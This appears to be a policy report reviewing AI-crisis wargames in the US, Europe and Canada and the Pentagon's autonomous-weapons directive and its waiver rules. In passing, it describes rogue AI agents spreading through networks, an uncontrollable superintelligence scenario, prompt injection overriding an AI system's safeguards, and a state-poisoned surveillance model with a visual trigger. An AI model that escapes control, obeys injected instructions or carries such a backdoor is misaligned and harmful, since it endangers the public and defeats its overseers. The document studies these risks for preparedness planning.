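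Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They also proposed monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work. ThinkTankWeekly's summary describes a consistent preference for resilience, including partnerships between government and companies and more medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs.

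Early warning was a good choice because it is useful however the other arguments are resolved. A system that detects an unusual outbreak works whether the virus came from a laboratory accident, a terrorist or an animal. It is what the Robot Insurgency players called a "no-regret" measure, and a more convincing one than isolating data centres, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's service. The finding also came from ten runs of the exercise, so it is better supported than a suggestion from a single group would be.

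But an early warning achieves little by itself. The agencies in Crimson Contagion disagreed about who was in charge, and learning of the outbreak a month earlier would not have settled that. The players in Viral Uplift were right to want countermeasures as well. Any plan should include both, because an early warning is valuable for the time it gives factories and hospitals to act.

### Crises without an attack

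In Two Moonshots, RAND's scenario about a race with China to build AGI, no one has died and no network has failed yet. In the other scenarios, deaths and broken machines at least prove that something has happened. The players in Two Moonshots argued about claims instead. Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge whether China could really reach AGI within 12 months and whether the American company that asked for help had really passed the threshold it described.

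Players who thought that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual processes. Players often advocated investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also identified ways to give laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Such steps to help American developers could make the relationship with China less stable.

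Setting rules aside is harder to justify in Two Moonshots than in a pandemic, when officials can point to people who are already sick and restore the rules once they recover. In the exercise, the justification is a forecast, made partly by a company that wants government support, and the race has no obvious end at which the rules would return. Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. The government should have that ability before it adopts the faster procedures, because otherwise officials would depend on the company's own case for relaxing the rules.

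RAND has also used the format to study economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers, and the games suggested that this could overwhelm existing safety nets. Such a crisis may have no culprit to find and no system worth shutting down, since the AI systems causing it are doing the work their owners bought them for. Legitimacy becomes a practical concern instead, because the government needs lasting public acceptance of its actions. RAND was sensible to include people other than national security officials, who are not the obvious group to rehearse this kind of crisis.

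### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran its exercise for members of the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and on competition with China. The players included the Republicans Michael McCaul, Eli Crane and Michael Guest and the Democrats Shri Thanedar and Pablo José Hernández, DiMolfetta reported. McCaul, a former chairman of the homeland security committee, led the members' participation.

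The lawmakers played US officials and policy advisers, much as RAND's players do, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026). The new element was an AI agent called Red Kraken, which played Beijing. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the institute's Benjamin Jensen and Emily Harding explain that the agent's training drew on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

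CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), the notice for the event, listed the consequences of China obtaining "Mythos-level" AI as one of the event's subjects. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is especially good at finding flaws in software. The premise resembles that of Cyber Surprise, except that China catches up with the United States instead of suddenly outmatching its defences.

The scenario begins in the summer of 2027, when a huge Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan. American officials can't tell whether Beijing is applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. Intelligence analysts suspect that Chinese hackers are targeting the ports, railways and airports that US forces would need. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run them, and whether moving American forces would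 deter China or escalate the crisis.

For the first decision, each side distributed a limited number of tokens across ten "attack surfaces", or places where an attacker might strike. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five concerned AI and data, and included stolen credentials, false sensor readings and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips in instructions that override an AI system's safeguards. A side won a surface if it had three more tokens there than its opponent. Play lasted three moves.

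| Move | What the lawmakers defended | What Red Kraken attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A mix of traditional infrastructure and AI weak points | West Coast ports, disrupting them for roughly three to five days |
| 2 | Major transport hubs, but not key commercial services | Ports again, along with logistics software and IT services |
| 3 | A broad range of targets | Undefended AI logistics software and the data behind it |

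CSIS concludes that China could gain a great deal from small disruptions. A few days' delay at the ports can spread to trucks, trains and warehouses, and leaders lose time working out whether an attack has begun. By the third move, the agent was corrupting the information people use to route cargo. This could be worse than stopping the cargo, because a planner who trusts a false schedule may send ammunition to the wrong port.

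The idea is plausible, but the rules account for some of the result. Suppose each side has 20 tokens to place on ten surfaces. If the defenders put two on every surface, an attacker can put five on each of four surfaces and win all four. If the defenders put five on each of four surfaces, an attacker who knows this can put three on each of the six empty ones and win all six. The defenders lose something either way if the attacker can see or guess where their tokens are. Red Kraken drew on the lawmakers' moves and had a second agent to help predict them. The exercise therefore illustrates the real difficulty of defending everything at once, but it can't measure how badly American ports would fare.

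This was a game as the HSEEP manual defines it, because it had an opponent and a scoring rule. It let the American players see an opponent react, which RAND's one-sided format doesn't. A software opponent could also overcome RAND's old objection that two-sided games can't be compared. Organisers can run the software hundreds of times against the same defence, changing one condition at a time. CSIS suggests varying the warning time, the order of attacks, the cooperation of private companies and the risk of escalation.

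CSIS goes too far when it says the game demonstrated how effectively a trained agent can mimic Beijing. As evidence, it notes that the agent's moves resembled real Chinese operations, including those of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has gained lasting access to American infrastructure. But the agent had learned from a record of such operations, so we should expect a resemblance whether or not Beijing would act that way in 2027. The record also includes only operations that somebody detected, so it may omit the most successful ones. There has been no war over Taiwan, so nobody can check the agent's moves against China's decisions in one.

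### What the lawmakers asked

Members played the game behind closed doors so that they could speak freely, and most of the questions known to have come out of it are McCaul's. These differ from the questions of RAND's players, who advise an imaginary President and so tend to ask what the executive can do and what it lacks.

McCaul was not sure that the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security were "fully utilizing" agents that simulate how a foreign power would respond to American decisions. This is an oversight question, and a congressional committee can pursue it by summoning officials to answer it.

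McCaul also wanted to explore including cyber weapons in foreign military sales or financing, through which the United States sells arms to other governments or helps them pay. The immediate concern was Taiwan, which McCaul called "ill-prepared" both militarily and in cyber defence. RAND's players in Cyber Surprise were unsure how to work with allies, and this proposal offers one definite way to work with a partner. But a cyber weapon often depends on an unrepaired flaw, so the seller has to leave the same flaw open in its own country's systems. The buyer can also copy the weapon, and an enemy who catches it in use can study it and use it in return. Selling defensive tools and training would avoid most of these problems and better address Taiwan's weakness.

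McCaul also concluded that the United States should gain a "decisive American lead in the AI race", having estimated before play began that China was three to five months behind. The game is not evidence for this view, though there may be other good reasons for it, because under the rules that CSIS describes, a token is worth the same however good either country's AI models are. To learn how much a lead matters, the organisers would have to change its size between games and compare the results.

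The proposals for legislation come from CSIS, which argues that Congress should renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act for a long period instead of repeatedly passing short extensions. The law protects companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats, so the voluntary system behind CISA's playbook partly depends on it. CSIS also supports the PILLAR Act, which would extend cybersecurity grants to states and local governments through the 2035 fiscal year, and the Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act, which is meant to increase federal funding and bring back an information-sharing centre for the states. The last of these bills dates from June 2026, a month before the exercise, so the exercise could at most have given the members of Congress who took part another reason to vote for it.

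Some of the advice to the executive branch would need less help from Congress. CSIS recommends that federal contracts and grants require backups that nobody can alter, tested ways to return an AI model to an earlier version, limits on what AI agents may do, and procedures for continuing work by hand. RAND's Robot Insurgency discussions also pointed to a need for manual backups. The two exercises had different players and threats, so their agreement supports this precaution more strongly than either exercise would alone.

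CSIS's most ambitious proposal is to test bills against an AI adversary while Congress is still drafting them. A committee could have the agent attack ports in an exercise, with and without a proposed grant, to see whether the money helped. CSIS has an interest in the proposal because it recommends institutes like itself for the work, but the idea deserves a trial. The main danger is that a bill could work well against one agent's tactics and badly against a real enemy. Committees could guard against this by using several agents from different builders and having human experts try to defeat the bill too.

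## Exercises with senior officials in Europe and Canada

Most of the companies that build the most advanced AI models are American, so players in the American exercises could assume that a President who needed information from them, or wanted a model switched off, would be dealing with firms under US law. Few other governments can assume that their own laws cover these firms. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have rehearsed an AI crisis as members of a cabinet, and in March 2025 Canadian officials spent a day working through several possible futures for AI.

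### A national champion that criminals exploit

RAND Europe ran the three European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials and two turns of RAND's "Day After" format (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Most players in RAND's Robot Insurgency were analysts, so the European results are better evidence of what officials think they lack.

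In the first turn, criminals use a fictional frontier model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety limits and open weights, so anyone can download it and run it without the developer's involvement.

The second turn makes whatever the players did in the first much less useful. A cabinet that had forced FlowGPT offline would have hurt its own champion and every honest customer, yet the criminals could now switch to the open model. Events would probably unfold more slowly in reality. The UK AI Security Institute has found that open-weight models consistently trail the best closed ones in its cyber tests, though the size of the gap is uncertain. A real cabinet might therefore have some months to repair its networks before an equivalent open model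 appeared.

The players first had to decide whether they were in a national crisis. Police routinely deal with an attack on one hospital, but the players had no rule for how many attacks, or how fast, would require the cabinet's involvement. They spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding, and afterwards wanted the government to agree on thresholds in advance. Such thresholds would have to count attacks across all victims, because otherwise hundreds of small thefts could each fall below them.

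Acting against FlowGPT's developer was awkward because ministers would have to admit a failure of oversight and accept the consequences of turning on a company they had promoted. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model and relied on what the developer volunteered. The players therefore wanted independent technical experts, and wanted to use public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. This result is not surprising, because the scenario gave them no independent information about the model and one of the organisers works in model testing, but the need is real.

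The players also didn't know which hospitals, power plants or government systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide whom to protect first. Their proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to staging simulated attacks on critical systems. They were clearer about public communication than the Robot Insurgency players, who had disagreed about what citizens should do. They preferred to give specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk rather than issue a broad warning or stay silent.

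Players also discussed whether to keep threat intelligence within a small group of trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. They found international negotiation too slow during the crisis and wanted arrangements that could start quickly, but they also saw the emergency as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations. Chatham House (2026) likewise expects that an AI crisis could briefly make international cooperation possible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety. But such an opening is useful mainly to people who already have a proposal. Chatham House has also argued that improvising everything would probably take too long, and recommends preparing tools for particular kinds of crisis without waiting for a comprehensive treaty.

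All these issues came up across the three sessions. The published summary pools the results without comparing countries, so it doesn't show whether, for example, the Dutch players were more cautious than the French. The countries' circumstances do differ. France has Mistral, a growing company that develops its own AI models, so the choice between protecting the public and protecting a national champion was probably least hypothetical for the French officials.

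### When the developer is abroad

The scenario made the players' task easier by giving them a domestic developer. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and that its models lag by six to 12 months. In a real crisis, the criminals would more likely use an American or Chinese model. A European cabinet could block access to that model at home, but this would not stop a gang on another continent from using it against European hospitals. The provider can close the gang's accounts, and the provider's own government is best placed to compel it to do so.

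On 12 June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. The US government could get a leading model switched off almost at once, which no European government could be sure of doing. The order also took the models away from people who might have used them for defence. If criminals were misusing an American model, a similar order might stop the attacks but also deprive a Dutch hospital of the tool it was using to find flaws in its network.

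AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argues that the ban's immediate harm was limited because other models could do most of the same work and European administrations did not yet depend deeply on American ones. It makes an exception for some cyberdefence uses, which are the ones relevant here. The United States lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Although short for an economy, that is a very long time for ministers handling a crisis like FlowGPT.

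How to interpret the order is disputed. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* argues that it may have reflected a legitimate security concern or been a misguided response, but that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. That view of the motive is reasonable, and the motive affects how likely a repeat is, but a crisis plan has to deal with the loss of access whatever the reason. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* draws this lesson and calls for alternatives that cyber defenders and operators of essential services could use. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the situation "something that can happen with overreliance on certain models".

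Relying on foreign developers for information is just as serious. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) notes that most governments depend on these developers' goodwill even to understand the threat from their models. According to AI Frontiers, the EU got access to Mythos about two months after Anthropic began sharing it with a small group of American organisations. Europe could remove some obstacles itself. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* suggests that Anthropic may have acted rationally in excluding Europe, and proposes a classified or restricted way to test such models under EU law without triggering broad duties of public disclosure.

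European governments also have some leverage. AI Frontiers points to the supply chain for advanced chips, which runs partly through the Netherlands, and to the data centres that AI companies need and Europe could build. This leverage is strong in a negotiation lasting years, but threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment is a poor way to reach a company's engineer the same day. For that, a government needs a contract, signed before the crisis, that names a contact and specifies what the company must disclose after an incident and how soon.

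France had rehearsed a different problem with an AI supplier in February 2025, at the international AI summit in Paris. In the scenario, described in *AI & Cyber* (2025) from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, hackers working for a state break into the supplier and poison a model that monitors an airport's security cameras. When a particular symbol appears in front of a camera, the model misbehaves, and the false alarm eventually leads to an evacuation. The exercise concerned attacks on AI systems, not a loss of control. The supplier was a victim and had good reason to cooperate, whereas FlowGPT's developer might have to give investigators evidence against its own product.

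### Brussels, the capitals and the lead ministry

An EU member state also shares power over AI with the EU. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, test it, ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine a provider that refuses. The Commission could use these powers only from August 2026, after the three exercises. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* explains that even now the Commission would usually act after a release, because the Act's pre-market checks cover AI systems for high-risk uses such as employment but not general-purpose models. Withdrawal would also do little about the open-weight model in the second turn once people had downloaded it.

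National security, however, remains with the member states. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight spring 2026* (2026), a group led by France pushed to keep the EU out of this area during negotiations on the Act. A commercial model like FlowGPT would probably still fall under the Commission's powers, but the national cabinet would decide whether the attacks were an emergency and what its intelligence services should do. The Commission might therefore have to judge a model without seeing the secret evidence against it. A cabinet with that evidence could restrict the model at home but would still need the Commission to act in the rest of the EU market. If the developer were a national champion, its home government might resist action that other members wanted.

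The EU practises part of its response in Cyber Europe, a series of exercises run by ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. The 2026 exercise involved attacks on transport. Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* reports that the exercise tested a revised crisis plan and, for the first time in the series, a reserve that provides help with incident response. Both would help FlowGPT's victims, but neither establishes who should act against the model.

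Several ministries within a government could claim the lead. The economics ministry may have funded the developer, the interior ministry may be responsible for the police, and another ministry may know most about AI. The funding ministry would have the best contacts at the company but also the most to lose from finding fault with it, so it would be better suited to advising than leading. ANSSI works under the French prime minister, while its German counterpart belongs to the interior ministry, so a German chancellor has to go through one more layer of government.

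Yvonne Rötter, a German lieutenant colonel who directs a military centre for digitalisation, said during a NATO cyber simulation that ministries sometimes "work beside each other but not with each other". The Financial Times' *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation* applied the remark to Germany's defence and interior ministries, among others. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, reported that Rötter also thought the NATO teams coordinated less well than a real crisis would require. Germany has had a similar problem with regulation. Kroet (2025), in *German government urged to start proper supervision of AI*, reported that it was among several countries to miss the August 2025 deadline for putting AI oversight authorities in place. The FlowGPT players wanted channels and institutions to coordinate the government's response, but their published priorities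 don't include choosing a lead ministry.

### Five futures in Ottawa

Canada's exercise began with the wider question of what kind of AI the government should prepare for. The Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, had warned in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023) that unexpected leaps in capability could lead to "moments of strategic surprise". On 26 March 2025, the office held a full-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

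Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios* explains how CIGI built the futures from three uncertainties about 2030. AI progress could follow any of five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably. The most advanced systems could belong to many developers, two rivals or a single one. The organisers chose five of the 30 possible combinations, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at most or all mental tasks.

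| Future | Situation in 2030 | A concern from the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is little better than in 2026 but more reliable and widely used | Security services may adapt too slowly to what others do with it |
| Precarious Precipice | AI does many expert tasks, and AGI seems one innovation away | People forget how to do essential work by hand |
| Hypercompetition | Rival companies or states each control an ASI | A misjudgement of who is ahead leads to a pre-emptive attack |
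| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only ASI | Adversaries strike before the gap grows too wide |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody can control the ASI | Events move faster than officials can decide |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider a controllable ASI highly unlikely on such a short timescale. They included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it, and because they wanted participants to see that even success would be dangerous. In the group that discussed a Chinese ASI, some called it the worst thing that could happen, and several described the United States as an ally whose values would reduce the risk. When asked what would happen if American politics changed, some thought it was pragmatic "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI". The order against Anthropic fifteen months later showed that such a hope provides little protection.

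The group on rogue ASI proposed stockpiles, citizen defence brigades and networks cut off from the internet. Some of RAND's players had also suggested civil defence. One participant compared these preparations to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams. Stockpiles and manual backups would be useful in an ordinary disaster, so even a government that doubts the scenario has good reason to pay for them.

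The workshop's main finding is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or ASI within five years. This finding partly reflects the workshop's choice of futures. The main text of CIGI's publication also adapts a background paper that participants received beforehand, so the appendix, which records their discussion, is better evidence of what they thought. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or ASI within five years would be too large to ignore. This justifies planning, which takes few resources, but it doesn't by itself justify burdensome measures such as international limits on how far society may automate.

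### Several futures or one crisis

The two methods produce different results. The FlowGPT players had to respond to one set of facts, so they found out what stopped them from acting, such as the lack of any survey of exposed systems. A plan based only on that session might be of little use against a different threat. The Ottawa groups did not have to make decisions in an emergency. CIGI could instead compare the futures and look for "no regrets" policies that would help in most or all of them, such as monitoring AI incidents, preparing a coordinated emergency response and protecting whistleblowers. These policies are the counterpart of the "no-regret" responses that RAND's players wanted.

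CIGI also lists "necessary bets", which are measures against the worst outcomes of a particular future. Governments would conventionally prepare these and carry them out only if needed, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that they may have to implement both kinds of measure as soon as possible. Some of the bets conflict. Those for the stall include rapid adoption of AI and fewer regulatory obstacles, while those for the precipice may include international limits on adoption. A government could draft both policies but could hardly pursue both fully. Workshop participants can recommend incompatible measures because nobody has to carry them out, but a cabinet in a crisis exercise would have to choose between them.

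Participants at both events wanted triggers for action. In Ottawa, they asked for measurable milestones in AI capability, each tied to a response, to give governments as much warning as possible. The European players wanted thresholds for how much harm turns an incident into a crisis. A government needs both, because a capability milestone might give it months to repair its networks before the attacks begin, and ministers can use a harm threshold to decide when to meet.

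The methods would work best in sequence. Officials could first consider several futures to identify measures that would be useful in many of them, then rehearse one crisis to see whether they can carry out those measures. Incident reporting, for instance, received wide support in Ottawa, but only a crisis exercise would show whether a company's report reached the right minister in time. The organisers could then repeat the crisis with a foreign developer, or after Washington had cut off access to its models.

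### The public record since the exercises

None of the four governments appears to have published a response to its exercise or attributed a policy change to it. The European results came out only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge their influence. In June, the European Commission said it was assessing the practical effects of the American order against Anthropic, but it was reacting to a real event.

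Canada has had longer to act on its workshop. Participants in Ottawa suggested creating a government "AI mission office" and designating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, but there is no public sign that the workshop led to either. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a later meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa, where policy specialists favoured a group of middle powers, potentially led by Canada. Cass-Beggs and da Mota had similarly advised other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading AI powers could join later. However, the meeting was about the International AI Safety Report, and nothing connects it to the workshop.

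Advocates have used the exercise more visibly than the government has. The Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a Canadian research network, cites it to argue that Canada should plan for AGI even though Canada will not build it. The network says the workshop concluded that governments must prepare for human-level or superhuman systems within five years, omitting the word "possibility" from CIGI's own finding.

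## The Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and its waivers

Players in the American and European exercises wanted rules on when officials should act on a dangerous AI system and who could authorise the action. Since 2012, the United States has had detailed public rules for one kind of AI, weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. These rules, set out in DoD Directive 3000.09, assign decisions to named officials and let one of them waive part of the procedure in an emergency. The directive's requirements are not set by statute, and in June 2026 the President ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days.

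### What the directive covers

The latest public version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems"* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that searches an area and picks which vehicle to hit meets this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft, attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

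The directive requires designers of both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 government paper that called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A commander can exercise this judgment without manually controlling the weapon, by deciding when, where and why to release one that then finds its own targets.

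Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 revision left key terms ambiguous. The criticism is fair, because two officers could disagree about whether a drone meets the standard and find nothing in the directive to settle it. Other provisions are easier to test. For example, a weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Testers can send a drone to search one valley for 20 minutes and see whether it stops at the edge.

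The directive only determines which systems need extra review, according to Lawfare, which describes the belief that it bans autonomous weapons as a widespread misperception, even inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That phrase usually means that a person selects or approves each target, but the directive includes an approval process for weapons that don't need a person to do this.

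The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that aren't weapons. It would cover an armed robot, but not an AI agent that orders fuel or the rogue agents in RAND's Robot Insurgency while they spread through computer networks.

The directive's definitions are nevertheless useful beyond weapons. A "failure" includes any inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed", whether the cause is hacking, bad code, human error or an unexpected situation. An "unintended engagement" is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. These terms cover a machine that works as built but against its operators' wishes. The White House could have used similar wording in NSPM-11, the President's June 2026 memorandum, whose definition of AI incident response leaves unclear whether that case counts.

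### The senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of senior approval on top of the usual acquisition checks. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use), it needs approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

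In the first review, the officials mainly examine designs and plans. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment, limits the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, and reduces the chance and consequences of failure. They also check that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. At the second review, the developers must demonstrate that trained operators can understand and switch off the system, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

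Four categories are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks by striking objects rather than people, while an operator supervises, such as a ship's gun that shoots down missiles;
- similar supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
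- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

These exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon. If a commander wants to use the ship's gun to hunt for targets on shore, the exemption no longer applies. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings change enough that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

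A working group of Pentagon policy, legal, testing, acquisition and AI staff supports the reviewers. Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that the group would "put the paper package together" and that senior officials would still make the decisions. Outsiders can't tell how demanding those officials are. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

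### What a waiver can and cannot lift

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need". Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require particular evidence.

Three officials must approve a weapon, but any one of them can request a waiver. An under secretary who supports a weapon but can't persuade the other two could therefore take the case to the Deputy Secretary. The Deputy Secretary would probably ask the others for their views, but the waiver clause doesn't require it.

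There is a good argument for some exception. If an enemy starts jamming the radio links to American drones, a review lasting months could lead to deaths, and an officer with no lawful way to hurry it may call the weapon semi-autonomous to avoid it. But the weapons the military rushes into battle are the ones that most need review. Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 text for still allowing waivers.

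The waiver clause covers only Section 4 of the directive, which sets out the senior review, and the policy paragraph that requires that review.

| Requirement | Can this waiver lift it? |
|---|---|
| Three senior officials approve the weapon before development and again before fielding | Yes |
| Those officials verify its design, testing and training | Yes |
| The design allows appropriate levels of human judgment | No |
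| The weapon goes through realistic testing | No |
| Lawyers review the weapon | No |
| Users follow the law of war and the rules of engagement | No |

Under Section 4 of the directive, the senior officials confirm that lawyers have completed the legal review, and the Deputy Secretary can waive that confirmation. A different section requires the military service or agency acquiring the weapon to carry out the review, and the waiver doesn't apply to that requirement.

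After a waiver, the standards still apply, but the three senior officials no longer check whether the weapon meets them. The Pentagon's operational testing office would still evaluate the systems it oversees. For other systems, the military service that wants the weapon might be the main judge of whether its own tests were good enough.

The Pentagon could remove the remaining requirements by rewriting the directive, but some of them are based on law that it can't waive. As KTVZ notes, the law of war makes commanders responsible for minimising civilian casualties as far as feasible, whatever technology they use.

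### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress requires the Pentagon to report its use of the waiver clause, but has neither written the clause into law nor prohibited it. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a section of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

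This partly fills the gap in the directive, because somebody now has to write down an expected duration. But it doesn't set a maximum, and the committees can't veto the waiver and may hear about it after the weapon has been used. NOTUS relayed reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American operation against Iran in 2026. Claude isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive, but a war at that pace could be over before a waiver notice was due.

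The law also applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon couldn't avoid it by renumbering the rules. But if a new version dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report. An older law would then matter more, because it requires the Secretary to tell the committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service. A third law requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires that report to cover legal reviews as well.

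Weapons in the exempt categories need no waiver, so the committees receive no waiver notices about them. The directive requires staff to document each decision that a weapon is exempt, but those records stay inside the department. To learn how much autonomy the military is using, a committee would need to request those records as well as count waivers.

### The order to revise the directive

DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reported that NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year afterwards to keep up with the "rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The deadline for the update was 3 September.

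The order followed a dispute over who sets the limits on military AI. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had instructed the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. If suppliers can't set limits by contract, more depends on the Pentagon's own rules, including this directive.

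A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that if an autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary could therefore gain a great deal by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong people.

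That last argument is the most interesting in the letter because it describes a failure that an enemy would have a reason to cause. The letter contained six questions to be answered by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS published its article, about a week after the letter. No draft of the new directive was public, so the letter's warnings were about what a revision might do.

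Others were less worried about a revision. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that policy on this technology could be outdated within six months. Horowitz trusted the military to want reliable weapons and considered the 2023 text adaptable, but thought Congress should legislate the human role in decisions about force. If Rounds is right, even a yearly review may be too slow, though officials would need time to learn from one version before writing the next.

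### The case for changing only the definitions

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July, argues for a limited update. It notes that a weapon's category depends on policy as well as engineering. Altius drones, made by the American defence company Anduril, can reportedly complete a whole mission alone, but operators have still made the final decision to attack. A machine capable of autonomy may therefore be used as a semi-autonomous weapon.

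The article's best example concerns a "specific target group", which the directive illustrates with a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose scouts find such a formation and, 20 minutes later, a commander launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. It isn't clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they may, software would determine which tanks in the area belonged to the group the commander chose.

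Just Security also recommends that the Pentagon decide how its categories apply to AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. This would help because the directive focuses on the weapon system, while much of the autonomy may be in the software that directs several weapons.

Changing the directive's definitions can reduce the number of weapons that need senior review, even if the paragraphs on review and waivers stay the same. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review. If the Pentagon defined a target group to include scattered tanks, a swarm that hunted them could count as semi-autonomous and need no approval from the three officials. The glossary is therefore the first place to look when comparing a new version with the old one.

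### The rules proposed in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own proposal on 10 June, five days after the President's order, as part of the fiscal year 2027 defence bill. Liang reports that the proposal would write the existing review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer abolish the review by itself, but it might still be able to waive it, depending on the final wording.

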